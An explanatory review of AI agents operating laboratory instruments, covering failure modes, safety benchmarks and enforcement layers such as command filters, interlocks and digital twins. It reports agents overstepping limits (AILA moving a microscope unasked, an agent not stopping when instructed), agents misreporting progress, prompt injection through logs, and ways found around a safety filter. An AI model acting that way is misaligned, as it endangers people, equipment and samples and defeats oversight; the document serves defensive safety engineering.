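All of these connections depend on software that someone else can change. When a manufacturer updates its library, a driver may stop with an error, which is easy to notice. But a driver can also be out of date and still run without errors. For instance, if a laboratory fits a longer gripper to a robot arm, the MHS reference file will still describe the old gripper until somebody changes the tag.

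Screen scripts need maintenance whenever a new version of the program renames a field or adds a window. A script that checks for the field before typing, as AutoRPA's do, will stop instead of entering a number in the wrong place. An agent can then repair the script, but a person should test the repaired version before it runs on a valuable sample.

A simulator like dos Reis and Dravid's lets a laboratory repeat its tests after every change without occupying the microscope. Tests on the simulator can't show whether the manufacturer has changed how the real instrument responds, so the laboratory also needs a short test on the hardware.

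If manufacturers supply and maintain the drivers, as MBF Bioscience plans to, much of this work will move to them. For other equipment, agents may reduce the time it takes. QuEra took weeks to set up its first laser, but when the team gave Claude a second wavelength, Claude found suitable settings in one unattended night, using the measurements and safety limits from the first setup.

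## What can go wrong when an agent drives physical equipment?

An agent that makes a mistake at an instrument can hurt someone, break the equipment, destroy the sample or produce wrong data. The mistakes are often ordinary, such as a skipped step or a wrong number, but a laboratory can't always undo the effects. Published accounts describe broken parts, spilled samples, stalled runs and false results. No published report seems to describe an injury or fire in a laboratory run by an agent, but few such laboratories have operated for long, and they may not report every accident.

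### Four kinds of harm

Injury and the release of hazardous material are the most serious harms, and an instrument's software often lacks the information needed to foresee them. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a centrifuge, which can spread infectious droplets when it spins a sample. The risk depends on what is in the tube and whether the rotor has a seal, and a typical device API reports neither.

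Damage to an instrument is usually easier to notice, but it can be expensive and can stop everyone else's work on a shared machine.

An instrument can ruin a sample worth more than the instrument. Tissue from a single patient or a crystal that took months to grow may be impossible to replace.

Wrong data can do harm for longer than other failures because nothing appears to have gone wrong. If an incubator's temperature sensor drifts, the display still shows the chosen temperature and the experiment finishes normally. In a self-driving laboratory, the software then uses the bad result to choose the next experiment.

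Existing severity scales don't cover all of this. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues) ranks programming errors by severity, from wasted chemicals to broken glassware to broken expensive equipment. Spilling a sample counts as the least serious outcome, which is reasonable for a common powder but not for a rare specimen. The scale has no level for injuries or wrong data.

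Preventing one harm can also cause another. Wattoo and colleagues' tool stops the experiment when it detects an unsafe command, but they warn that this could leave a robot arm holding a volatile chemical where a person might bump into it.

### Why undoing, retrying and sandboxing often fail

A laboratory can't undo some of an agent's mistakes the way a programmer can restore an earlier version of a damaged file. It can't recover a reagent that an experiment has used up or clean a well that a dirty pipette tip has contaminated.

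A command that seems easy to reverse may have no counterpart that undoes it. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents prepared the metal tip of a microscope by applying short voltage pulses. One agent applied two identical 5-volt pulses, each lasting a thousandth of a second. After the first, the end of the tip had several points instead of one. The second sharpened it, and the agent could not have predicted either result.

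Retrying a command is risky when the agent can't tell whether the first attempt worked. Suppose an agent tells a pump to add 5 ml of acid and the reply never arrives. The pump may have added all of the acid, some of it or none, so repeating the command could leave up to 10 ml in the vessel. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that after a communication timeout, a script often can't tell whether its command was carried out. "Turn the valve to position 5" is normally safe to repeat because the valve ends up in the same place, but "add 5 ml" and "move down five steps" are not, because each repeat adds to what was already done.

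A retry can also make the fault worse, as when Claude's repeated attempts stirred more bubbles into Genentech's protein solution.

A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system in which an agent can make mistakes without consequences. A simulated instrument can serve as one and catch many invalid commands, but it simulates only the faults its programmers thought to include.

### How errors arise on the screen

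A computer-use agent chooses each action from a screenshot, and the equipment can change before the agent acts. For example, the agent might see that a microscope's chamber is under vacuum, spend a few seconds choosing its next action, and try to switch on the beam after a leak has let air in. Unless the instrument blocks the action, the beam will come on in a chamber that is no longer under vacuum.

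An unexpected dialog can change what a click or key press does. If the agent presses Enter to confirm a scan's settings just as a prompt to overwrite an existing file appears, the key press may erase an earlier measurement. The agent may not notice, because the dialog closes before the next screenshot.

If an agent clicks the control next to the one it intended, the consequences can be very different. On an electron microscope, for example, the button that pumps air out of the chamber might be beside the one that lets air in. The agent's written plan would still look correct to anyone who read it later.

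The agent may also respond too slowly for the process it controls. If a heater warms by 2 °C per second and the agent takes five seconds to read the screen and click, the temperature rises by 10 °C between decisions.

Checking the screen after each action catches some of these errors. *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (2026) describes a system that controls a magnetic microscope by replaying a researcher's recorded mouse and keyboard input with new values, then reading the screen to verify the result. This check can catch a wrong number in a field before the measurement starts, but when a button acts immediately, it can only detect the damage afterward.

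### How errors arise through an API

Wrong units are dangerous when the number looks reasonable in either unit. Yang, Chen and colleagues note that some centrifuges take their speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and others take the force on the sample as a multiple of gravity. The two are related by

*F* = 1.118 × 10⁻⁵ × *r* × *N*²

where *F* is the force, *r* is the radius in centimetres and *N* is the speed in rpm. With a radius of 10 cm, 3,000 rpm produces about 1,000 times gravity. If an agent wants 3,000 times gravity but the centrifuge reads the number as rpm, the sample gets only a third of the intended force and may not separate. In the opposite case, the centrifuge runs at about 5,200 rpm and applies three times the intended force. A check on the permitted range would accept 3,000 in both cases.

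A wrapper can also hide the instrument's state. Some devices reply as soon as they receive a command, while others reply only after carrying it out, so an agent that takes "OK" to mean "finished" could start the next step too early. A reading may also be correct but incomplete. Yang, Chen and colleagues cite an incubator manual that recommends waiting at least two hours after the display reaches the chosen temperature. If a wrapper reports only the displayed value, an agent could start a long experiment too soon.

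Some devices fail without reporting an error. When Wattoo and colleagues told one of their test robot arms to move to an impossible position, it ignored the command and carried on. If the skipped move was a detour around an obstacle, the arm would go straight from its old position to the next one and hit the obstacle. Another arm stopped with an error message when it couldn't calculate a path.

Speed makes all these mistakes worse. An agent can write a short loop that puts the wrong concentration into all 96 wells of a plate before anyone has seen the first result. Yang, Chen and colleagues warn that when a laboratory runs large batches of AI-generated experiments, faults that a person at the bench might have noticed, such as contamination, can spread through the whole queue.

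With either kind of interface, an agent can also mistake text it reads for an instruction. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a log, web page or screenshot through the same input, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. An old note in a log that reads "repeat the calibration" might prompt the agent to do so. Someone could also plant such text deliberately, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent controls an instrument, following the planted text could move equipment, whereas an agent that only summarises files might write a misleading summary.

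### Lowering a probe towards a sample

A scanning tunnelling microscope shows how these errors can cause physical damage. It holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre or so above a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap even though the tip and surface don't touch, and the microscope measures the resulting current, which depends on the gap *d*:

*I* ∝ exp(−2*κd*)

For a typical metal, 2*κ* is about 23 per nanometre, so the current grows roughly tenfold each time the tip moves 0.1 nm closer. Hitting the surface can blunt the tip and scar the sample.

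The numbers in the two versions below are invented. In the first, the agent uses an API and wants to lower the tip by 50 nanometres from 2 micrometres above the surface. It calls the function with 50, but the function takes micrometres. Since 50 micrometres is a normal distance for a tip still far from the surface, the software accepts the command and drives the tip into the sample. If the wrapper returns only "move complete" and not the current, the agent doesn't learn about the collision, and a loop would then send the next command to a damaged tip.

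An agent working through the screen might enter the correct distance and still crash the tip. If the tip is 60 nm from the surface and descending at 20 nm per second, it will reach the surface in three seconds. An agent that takes five seconds to read a screenshot and respond would see a current near zero in one image and a collision in the next. Even if the agent reacted in time, a dialog might cover the Stop button, or a misplaced click might switch off the automatic control of the tip's height.

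An agent using the screen might notice a sudden jump in the current, which the manufacturer's program normally displays but a limited wrapper would leave out. But a language model is too slow to steer the last part of the descent through either route. A microscope's own electronics can respond to the current in a fraction of a second, so the agent should start the built-in approach procedure instead of steering the descent itself.

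Cheng and colleagues' experiments show what happened on a real microscope. Their agents used an API wrapper, and the task was to turn a poor tip into one that could image individual atoms. In one run without human help, an agent did this in 71 minutes. When a partial scan showed a bump rising towards the tip, it stopped and withdrew. Three other episodes went less well:

- **A command with a side effect.** One way to reshape a tip is to press it repeatedly against the surface. During training, an agent used a "ramp" command, which changes a setting in steps, to reach the strength it wanted. This made each press last far longer than planned. The command's own result didn't make the problem obvious, and a person had to correct it.
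- **A stuck motor.** The motor that moves the tip across the sample jammed. The agent guessed that the tip had walked off the crystal onto the glue, so it commanded longer moves. After the operator explained the problem and raised the motor's voltage, the agent commanded another 6,000 steps. Later analysis showed that the tip had moved only about 6.5 nm.
- **A bent tip.** The researchers deliberately installed a bent tip without telling the agent. It reported that it could see the atomic lattice, and the operator rejected the report. The agent later noticed current spikes over a smooth area but never worked out that the tip was bent.

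The stuck motor could have caused a collision if it had suddenly come free during one of the longer moves. The agent eventually realised that it couldn't work out where the tip was from the number of steps it had commanded. In a later run, Claude Opus 5 was warned about the jam from the start, moved 200 to 500 steps at a time and checked its position after each move. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini received the same warning but still commanded moves of up to 3,000 steps.

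The bent tip is weaker evidence that the agent judged poorly. The human who took over couldn't get a good image either, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the available measurements may not have been enough to identify the cause. A person could have seen the bend under an ordinary microscope, but the agent had no way to use one.

### Recorded accidents

The clearest records of broken equipment involve scripts written by people. Wattoo and colleagues worked with the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, where a robot arm places vials inside a machine that weighs out powder. The machine's glass door has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it. A researcher at the lab also described driving a robot arm into nearby equipment.

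Wattoo et al. then asked a colleague to introduce mistakes into scripts for a cheaper copy of the setup. Changing one height coordinate from 0.10 to 0.08 made the arm hit the platform with the vial it was holding, smashing the vial. In another case, the script omitted the command to pick up the vial, and the rest of the experiment continued without one. An agent that writes scripts could make the same mistakes, but these tests don't show how often.

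*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes less dramatic, everyday failures at A-Lab, where runs stop when a rack jams, a sample spills or a starting powder runs out. If this happens at night, a graduate student gets an alert, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed.

Agents have also drawn wrong conclusions from real experiments. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google system in which agents design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot and revise their designs. The system was searching for molecules that bind to the protein myoglobin and wrongly identified one as an improvement. Control experiments, which check whether something else could explain a result, showed that the molecule didn't really recognise the protein. The system changed its design rules and got better results in the next round. Without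 the controls, it would have kept basing designs on a wrong conclusion, even though the equipment was working normally.

In another recorded event, AILA moved an atomic force microscope without being asked. The researchers described a potential danger but no damage.

### Projected accidents

Much of the literature on laboratory safety describes accidents that could happen. *PREVENT* (2025) points out that a mobile robot's distance and force sensors may miss a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a spill on the floor. The robot's lithium-ion battery could also explode in a fire. *Chemist Eye* (2025) adds that robots might keep working during a fire unless someone shuts them down.

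These hazards are plausible because chemical spills, fires and explosions have killed people in conventional laboratories. *Safe-SDL* (2026) notes that traditional safety rules assume a person is present to notice a problem and intervene. Without that person, an automated laboratory may respond more slowly. This evidence doesn't establish how likely an accident is.

Simulated failures have the same limit. *LabRobFail* (2026) presents more than 20,000 simulated robot runs that cover 11 types of failure, from poor grasping to logic errors. The data can help train and test software that detects faults, but because the researchers inserted the failures themselves, a laboratory can't use it to learn which faults to expect most often.

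### Can models recognise a hazard?

Two benchmarks test whether models can recognise laboratory dangers. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios. In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates, and the model has to list the risks that remain even if nobody makes a mistake.

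GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, at 86.55%. Models did worse when they had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves. GPT-4o mini had the highest score on that task, 67.85%, partly because it gave longer lists and so had more chances to match the expected answers. When every model had to name the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better.

The models were also better at naming common hazards (about 70% on average) than at identifying ways people might misuse the equipment (about 53%). Identifying misuse seems more relevant to an agent that operates the equipment. The models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

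In March 2026, *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues) tested more than 30 newer models on 164 tasks set around a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. Four cameras on a robot photographed each scene. Some tasks were harmless, while others required the model to check something first, to stop and alert a person, or to refuse.

The models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a second part, they had to identify the hazards, estimate the level of risk and write a plan of action. The safety score combines ten measures from the second part. The last column of the table shows how often a model underestimated the risk in the two most dangerous categories.

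| | Multiple choice | Safety score | High risks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5 | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |

Of these models, o3 scored highest on the multiple-choice questions but underestimated high risks most often. Sun, Chi and colleagues also found that models tended to overlook transparent glassware, which is a serious weakness in a laboratory.

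The safety score overstates how many dangers the models missed. Six of its ten measures compare a model's list of hazards with one made by human annotators, and several of these also penalise extra items. GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors on the annotators' lists, but only 42% of the factors it named were on them. Many of its errors were therefore false alarms, which could waste time but are less dangerous than missed hazards.

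The rate of underestimated risks is more worrying, although it includes some milder errors, such as when a model's answer is to stop and call someone but it should have refused the task. Several generations of models have appeared since these tests, and newer ones may do better.

Neither benchmark shows how an agent would behave at the bench. The questions tell the model to look for hazards, but an agent running an instrument has another goal and would have to notice a hazard without being prompted. The agent may also lack a camera that shows the hazard. No equipment moves in LABSHIELD, so a model can write a safe plan that a robot would fail to carry out. A poor score is still a good reason not to rely on a model's judgement of risk.

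*Labference* (2026) scores choosing an action separately from carrying it out. In one task, a robot has to bring the load on a balance to a target by adding standard weights. If the target is 200 g and the balance reads 150 g, the robot should add 50 g. If the weight misses the pan, the reading stays at 150 g and the robot has to try again.

A system controlled by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials, which would have earned it full marks on a written test, but it completed only eight because it sometimes dropped the weight. It was also slow to decide what to do. Some models trained to control robots directly had the opposite problem and successfully moved the wrong weight.

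## Where can safety limits be enforced on each route?

A safety limit protects equipment from a mistaken agent only if something other than the agent enforces it. A laboratory can place limits in the agent's instructions, a filter on its commands, a simulation, the manufacturer's program, the instrument's firmware or the physical equipment. All of these except the instructions can still work when the agent is wrong, as long as it can't change or bypass them. A filter or simulation can do little with clicks and key presses, so when an agent works through the screen, the laboratory depends mostly on limits in the manufacturer's program, the firmware and the physical equipment.

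### From the instructions to the hardware

The easiest place to put a limit is the agent's prompt, but a prompt can't block anything. The agent may overlook a rule such as "never exceed 30 kV", or apply it in the wrong units. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example. An agent tried to upload instructions to a thin-film deposition machine, and the control software rejected three uploads because it was in local mode. The agent had instructions to stop in such a case, but it kept checking whether the mode had changed. This did no damage because the software continued to reject the uploads.

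A filter is a separate program that checks each command on its way to the instrument. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) defines safety filters as mechanisms that keep a running system safe even when its main controller does not. A filter can be as simple as dos Reis and Dravid's check on the tilt of a microscope stage. Drivers for the Model Hardware Standard can enforce limits at the same point. A filter works only if every command passes through it and its limits are correct.

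A range check examines one value at a time, while a simulation runs the whole plan on a model of the equipment. The simulation can therefore catch individually permitted commands that add up to a dangerous result, such as ten additions of 5 ml to a 40 ml vessel. It will miss any problem that the model leaves out.

The manufacturer's program may refuse a value, grey out a button or display a warning. These checks protect the instrument from both people and agents, but only if they use that program. An agent working through the screen can still dismiss a warning by clicking OK.

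Firmware runs inside the instrument, so its limits apply to both routes. *Safe-SDL* recommends running the last layer of safety software on dedicated hardware with mathematically verified firmware. This layer would block an unsafe command even if all the software above it had failed. Penkov and colleagues' machine similarly uses a separate industrial controller to run the vacuum system. The computer that receives the agent's instructions can read the state of the vacuum but can't change it.

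Physical protection needs no software. A switch can cut the power to an X-ray source when someone opens the door, and a relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high. These devices also act quickly. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which can take a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, far too fast for a person or a language model to intervene. But physical protection tends to be crude, so a relief valve, for example, can stop a vessel from bursting without saving the experiment inside it.

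### A request for 300 kV

Suppose an agent asks for 300 kV on a scanning electron microscope with a maximum of 30 kV. The mistake is plausible, because 300 kV is a common setting on transmission electron microscopes. Through a programmatic interface, the request might look like this:

```
set_voltage(kV=300)
```

A programmatic call to a microscope contains the setting's name, value and unit, so a filter can compare the value with the limit and reject an out-of-range call before it reaches the instrument. The error message can include the permitted range so that the agent can correct the call.

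On the screen, the agent clicks on a field and types 300. A filter would receive only the position of the click and three key presses. It couldn't simply block those keys, because 300 might be an acceptable value in another field, such as magnification. To identify the selected field, the filter would have to interpret the screen about as well as the agent does.

| Place | Through a programmatic interface | Through the screen |
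|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent may ignore or misread the limit | The same |
| Filter | Rejects 300 because it exceeds 30 | Receives a click and three key presses |
| Simulation | Rejects the plan if the model includes the limit | Needs a working copy of the manufacturer's program |
| Manufacturer's program | May reject the value, if the command goes through it | May reject the value, change it or show a warning |
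| Firmware | May reject the value | The same |
| Hardware | The power supply may be unable to exceed 30 kV | The same |

If the manufacturer's program refuses an excessive value, the microscope is safe. Some programs instead change the value to the nearest permitted one, which may not protect the sample. If the agent leaves the decimal point out of 3.00 kV, a program that lowers the resulting 300 kV to its 30 kV limit would apply ten times the intended voltage.

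A laboratory can add a read-back, in which a separate program reads the field after the agent has typed and before it clicks Apply. The program has to compare the value with the microscope's limit. If it only checks that the field matches the value the agent chose, it will catch typing errors but approve a chosen value of 300 even when that exceeds the limit. A read-back also comes too late if the microscope applies each value as soon as the agent enters it. If the program reads the number from a screenshot, it could miss a decimal point.

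It is usually safer for the agent to operate the screen through a typed function. For example, the agent calls `set_voltage`, ordinary code checks the voltage against the limit, and a script does the clicking and typing. The agent must not also have free use of the mouse, or it could bypass the function.

These checks might not stop a request for 20 kV on a delicate polymer that needs 2 kV. The microscope can safely produce 20 kV, so the laboratory would need a separate limit for the sample.

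### When the screen offers more protection

A programmatic interface can also be the more dangerous route. For example, while the beam is on, a microscope's program might grey out the Vent button, which lets air into the chamber. A person or an agent using the screen then can't click it, but a command sent straight to the valve would bypass the program and its check. Air would enter with the beam on unless the firmware or an electrical interlock also blocked the valve.

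The motor controller described earlier has this kind of gap. Its graphical interface omits a few sensitive commands, but an agent with access to the serial connection could still send them.

A wrapper that calls the manufacturer's program's own functions may keep that program's checks, while one that communicates directly with the devices may have to recreate them. An engineer writing a wrapper should therefore find out which protections come from the manufacturer's screen and which are enforced at a lower level.

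### Interlocks on a shared path

Penkov and colleagues' machine applies the same interlocks to the agent and to the operator panels. It performs magnetron sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a solid target and they settle on a sample as a thin film. The agent had to make an X-ray mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nm thick. It wrote recipes in the machine's own language and submitted them through an MCP server.

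The control software, rather than the agent or the MCP server, enforces five protections:

1. The agent server doesn't start without a licence.
2. Each agent has a key with a level of access. The Read level has 12 tools for inspecting the machine. The Recipe level adds four for checking, uploading, starting and aborting recipes. The Manual level adds one for commanding devices directly.
3. A setting for the whole installation can lower the level of every key.
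4. The software checks each command against the key's level.
5. Interlocks run in the part of the software that controls the hardware, on the path that also serves the operator panels.

An interlock that blocks an action from a panel also blocks the equivalent request from the agent. The agent in the experiments had only Recipe access, so it could affect devices only by running a recipe.

Penkov and colleagues did not deliberately try to break these protections. They describe the protections from the documentation and source code and don't claim that these would resist an attack. The experiments tested whether the agent could make mirrors, and every multilayer run reached its last step without an alarm, so the runs probably tested the interlocks very little. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, which is another reason to want an outside test.

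Several mistakes passed all the checks. In one run, the machine completed the recipe on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the sample and no sensor could detect its absence. In the first two mirrors, the recipe was valid and the machine ran it correctly, but the layer pairs were about 20% too thick because carbon was depositing 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated. The agent then used X-ray measurements of the mirrors to correct the timing, reducing the error to 2.3% and then 0.8%.

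The researchers also found that the machine's configuration file had the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves swapped. An agent could have written a correct recipe from that description and still opened the wrong valve, and none of the five protections would have detected the error. The researchers corrected the labels before the agent used the real machine.

The machine's replies could also mislead the agent. A tool reported success as soon as the control software accepted a request. If an interlock then refused the request, the refusal appeared only later, in the event log. The software also accepted one incorrectly formatted power-supply command, discarded it and recorded nothing, so the supply stayed off. An agent should therefore read the device's state after each command, but even this can fail. In the first run, the power-supply readings were out of date, and the agent couldn't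 tell that no plasma had formed. A person at the machine saw the problem and told the agent to abort.

An abort started a shutdown that took about 30 seconds, and an open dialog on the operator's screen could delay the shutdown until someone closed it. When a fault paused a recipe, the machine didn't close any valves, so gas kept flowing. A laboratory can't assume that a pause or an abort has made the equipment safe, even if the agent requested it at the right time.

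### A permit for every command

In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) use a filter and a simulator as the main protection. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, controls a trapped-ion experiment, in which electric fields hold charged atoms in a vacuum while lasers cool them and change their state. The agent writes its own scripts for ARTIQ, a control system common in such experiments, so the researchers couldn't rely on a short list of safe functions.

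The agent can connect only to the filter, which forwards a tool call only if it has a valid token. The token is a permit for that call with exactly those contents. For a script that the agent has written, the filter issues a token automatically in four steps:

1. It searches the code for forbidden operations, such as attempts to run other programs on the computer.
2. It runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer, which lists every operation the script would perform.
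3. It compares each frequency, voltage, pulse and other setting with the limits for that device.
4. If everything is within the limits, it issues the token and forwards the script.

The filter blocks the script if a value is too high or the simulator is unavailable. Some sensitive actions need a token from a person, including switching off the field that holds the ions, which would lose them all. The agent may not operate the valve that lets oxygen into the chamber, and it has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

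The filter checks what the script would do to the hardware, so the agent can't exceed a limit by raising a voltage in many small steps. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same script and limits produce the same result, and the agent can't change it with a persuasive explanation.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter much more thoroughly than Penkov and colleagues tested theirs. They ran 1,932 scripts, from ordinary calibrations to deliberate attempts at evasion, and about 250 tests of other parts of the software. They used a second laboratory's live control hardware, with no ions in the trap. The filter blocked every script that openly tried to exceed a configured limit, including scripts that put the value in a recorded sequence or built it up over a loop. All attempts to reuse a single-use token failed. The filter also approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts.

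The tests revealed several ways around the filter. The search for forbidden code can miss an operation written in an unusual form. The simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the device drivers, so the hardware may do something that the simulation doesn't show. A separate function that scans files can also run a script before the filter reviews it. Wang and colleagues left that path open for efficiency but plan to close it.

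They also plan to replace the list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code. In the tests, every script that evaded the search used an indirect method, such as giving a function another name, while the ordinary calibration scripts called devices directly. A list of permitted code would reject unfamiliar code by default, but it would also reject some harmless scripts.

Scripts that act on their own measurements are harder to check, because the simulator always reports that the light detector has counted zero photons. If a script contains the rule "if the count is above five, increase the laser power", the simulation never runs that increase. Testing every possible path soon becomes impractical, since 20 measurements with two outcomes each would create more than a million. The filter rejects scripts that obviously branch on a measurement, but it can miss those in which the branch is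 disguised.

Some protection depends on how people configure the filter. Several lasers may each be within their own limits but together deliver too much power, so someone has to set a limit for the total. The filter also saves its approvals of scripts, so if the operator lowers a limit without clearing the old approvals, a script that exceeds the new limit could still run.

Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about devices with no configured limits. They write in the design description that the filter blocks such a device and refers the script to a person, but in the test summary they write that the device passes. A laboratory adopting the system would need to test how the filter handles these devices before connecting anything new.

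The filter enforces hardware limits but doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense. The agent built working calibrations for cooling and controlling the ions, but it had more trouble cancelling magnetic noise from the power lines. It kept adjusting the same two settings after they had stopped helping, and repeatedly said it had finished. People had to suggest a better approach and point out fits that would have exaggerated the result. The filter didn't block these mistakes because none of them broke a hardware limit.

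### Safe-SDL's correcting filter

The filters described so far accept or reject a command. *Safe-SDL* also proposes one that changes an unsafe command by as little as possible. It starts by writing each limit as a function *h* that is positive or zero when the equipment is safe. For a reactor at temperature *T* that must not exceed 100 °C,

*h* = 100 − *T*

The filter then requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

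where *γ* determines how quickly the reactor may approach the limit. For this reactor, the rule means that the temperature can't rise faster than *γ*(100 − *T*). If *γ* is 0.1 per second, the fastest permitted rise is 3 °C per second at 70 °C, 1 °C per second at 90 °C and 0.1 °C per second at 99 °C.

If the agent asks for 2 °C per second, the filter allows it at 70 °C but reduces it to 1 °C per second at 90 °C. With several limits, such as temperature and pressure, the filter looks for the command that satisfies all of them and is closest to the agent's. Engineers call *h* a control barrier function.

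The mathematics guarantees safety only if the model of the reactor is accurate, the sensors are working and the equipment can respond in time. If the heater stays hot after it switches off, the temperature may still pass 100 °C. Correcting a command also changes the experiment, so the agent needs to know that the sample heated more slowly than the command specified.

This method suits quantities that change continuously. For separate actions, such as adding a liquid, *Safe-SDL* borrows the idea of a transaction from databases. The software records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the action and checks the predicted result against the limits. If the result is within them, the software carries out the action, monitors the sensors and confirms the final state. If something fails, it aborts and rolls back, but this restores only its own records, not the contents of a flask.

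In one example, an agent plans to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the plan, and the agent revises it to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The simulation has to cover the whole process, because a check of only the final temperature might have missed the spike.

*Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but doesn't identify the reaction, and it leaves results from real deployments to later versions, so it is better to treat the example as an illustration. The framework combines established methods from control engineering, but the paper offers no evidence yet of how well they work together in a laboratory.

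### VERID's digital twin

Google has built and tested VERID, the software behind the molecule-design system that was misled about myoglobin. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes the software, which Google Research announced in October 2026 in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*. VERID draws on *Safe-SDL* in writing limits that a program can check and in testing each plan before it runs.

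VERID keeps a digital twin of a liquid-handling robot and the equipment around it. The twin records the position of each plate, the contents of each well and the number of unused pipette tips. When an agent proposes a block of commands, VERID runs them on a copy of the current twin. This can catch an attempt to pipette through a lid, draw liquid from an empty well or overfill a container. Just before the real run, VERID checks the block again in case the state has changed.

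The twin keeps its state from one block to the next, unlike a simulation that starts afresh each time. In one experiment, communication failed while the robot was diluting the last of four dyes. The twin still had a record of the first three, so the agent could continue from the fault without repeating them.

In the same experiment, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips needed at least 72.0 mm, but the trough was 71.2 mm long, so VERID rejected the move. The agent then mixed the dye with seven tips.

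That solution was safe for the robot but distorted the measurements. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips, which later washed into the samples and added about 4.9 µL to an intended 12 µL, or 41%. The eighth tip had stayed dry during the mixing, so its correct sample looked about 28% too weak. The agent found the cause by leaving a different tip dry and seeing the apparent fault move to it. The twin had tracked the volumes and positions but didn't model the film.

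VERID also approved a dilution series that went wrong. Each step should have halved the concentration, but the robot was pipetting at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, so it carried forward about 70% of the dye instead of 50%. The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing, and a person found the cause from the video. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing at different heights brought each step close to the intended halving.

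These examples come from three case studies with food dyes and water. They show that VERID can catch a real geometric error, but Delley and colleagues give no overall rate of missed errors or false alarms, and they didn't test VERID with deliberate attacks, as Wang and colleagues did with their own system. VERID also has rules against hazardous combinations of chemicals, but experiments with dye and water couldn't test them. A check for dangerous genetic sequences is planned but not yet in place. According to 张, Google describes the system as a research prototype, and people still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot.

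## How should people supervise the agent and keep records?

A person can stay in control of an agent without approving every measurement if they set the experiment's limits beforehand and ordinary software enforces them. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues tested this arrangement on a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument at the University of Toronto (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026).

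The agent, which used Claude Opus 5, had to find the best way to turn p-toluidine into an azo dye. People prepared a plate by hand with six oxidants in four amounts each, plus four control wells. The agent then decided which of the 28 wells to measure and interpreted the results.

### One approval for a whole campaign

The researchers and the agent share an online project room. A campaign runs as follows:

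1. The researcher explains the goal, and the agent drafts the limits. These cover the objective, the quantity to compare, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the permitted wells.
2. The researcher approves or denies the draft. A separate switch allows the agent to register plates and submit single injections outside a campaign.
3. The agent chooses a well. Software checks the request against the limits, reserves the instrument and adds the measurement to a queue.
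4. When the measurement finishes, a background program copies the data into the room and wakes the agent, which analyses the data and chooses the next well.

The agent can't send commands directly to the instrument, approve its own campaign, delete records or edit the history of its tool calls. It rereads the campaign's saved records at each turn, so the work can continue after the software restarts.

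In the physical campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. Three requests were for wells already in the queue, and three repeated an identical call. Two conflicted with another use of the instrument, and two tried to start a campaign that already existed. One arrived when the queue was full, and one came before the researcher had allowed the agent to run anything. The agent once worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

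The largest amount of potassium permanganate gave the most product. The next three oxidants gave only about 7% to 8% of that response and were too close together to rank. The manufacturer's software gave the same top result, and three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product.

The approval step did not cover later changes to the injection limit. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign record. The change had no effect this time because the campaign used exactly 20 injections, but a limit gives little protection if someone can change it without repeating the approval step.

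Liu and colleagues also didn't test the emergency stop during the campaign. It is designed to block new submissions but let an injection that has already started continue.

### Did the agent choose well?

The agent measured every well in the physical campaign, so the campaign couldn't show whether the agent would make good choices with fewer injections. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns, with limits from 1 to 28 injections. A simulator returned the stored data for each well the agent chose.

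The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. A random order would take an average of (28 + 1)/2 = 14.5 injections. With a limit of eight or more, the agent identified the best well every time. It succeeded in two of three campaigns with a limit of four, and in none with a limit of one or two.

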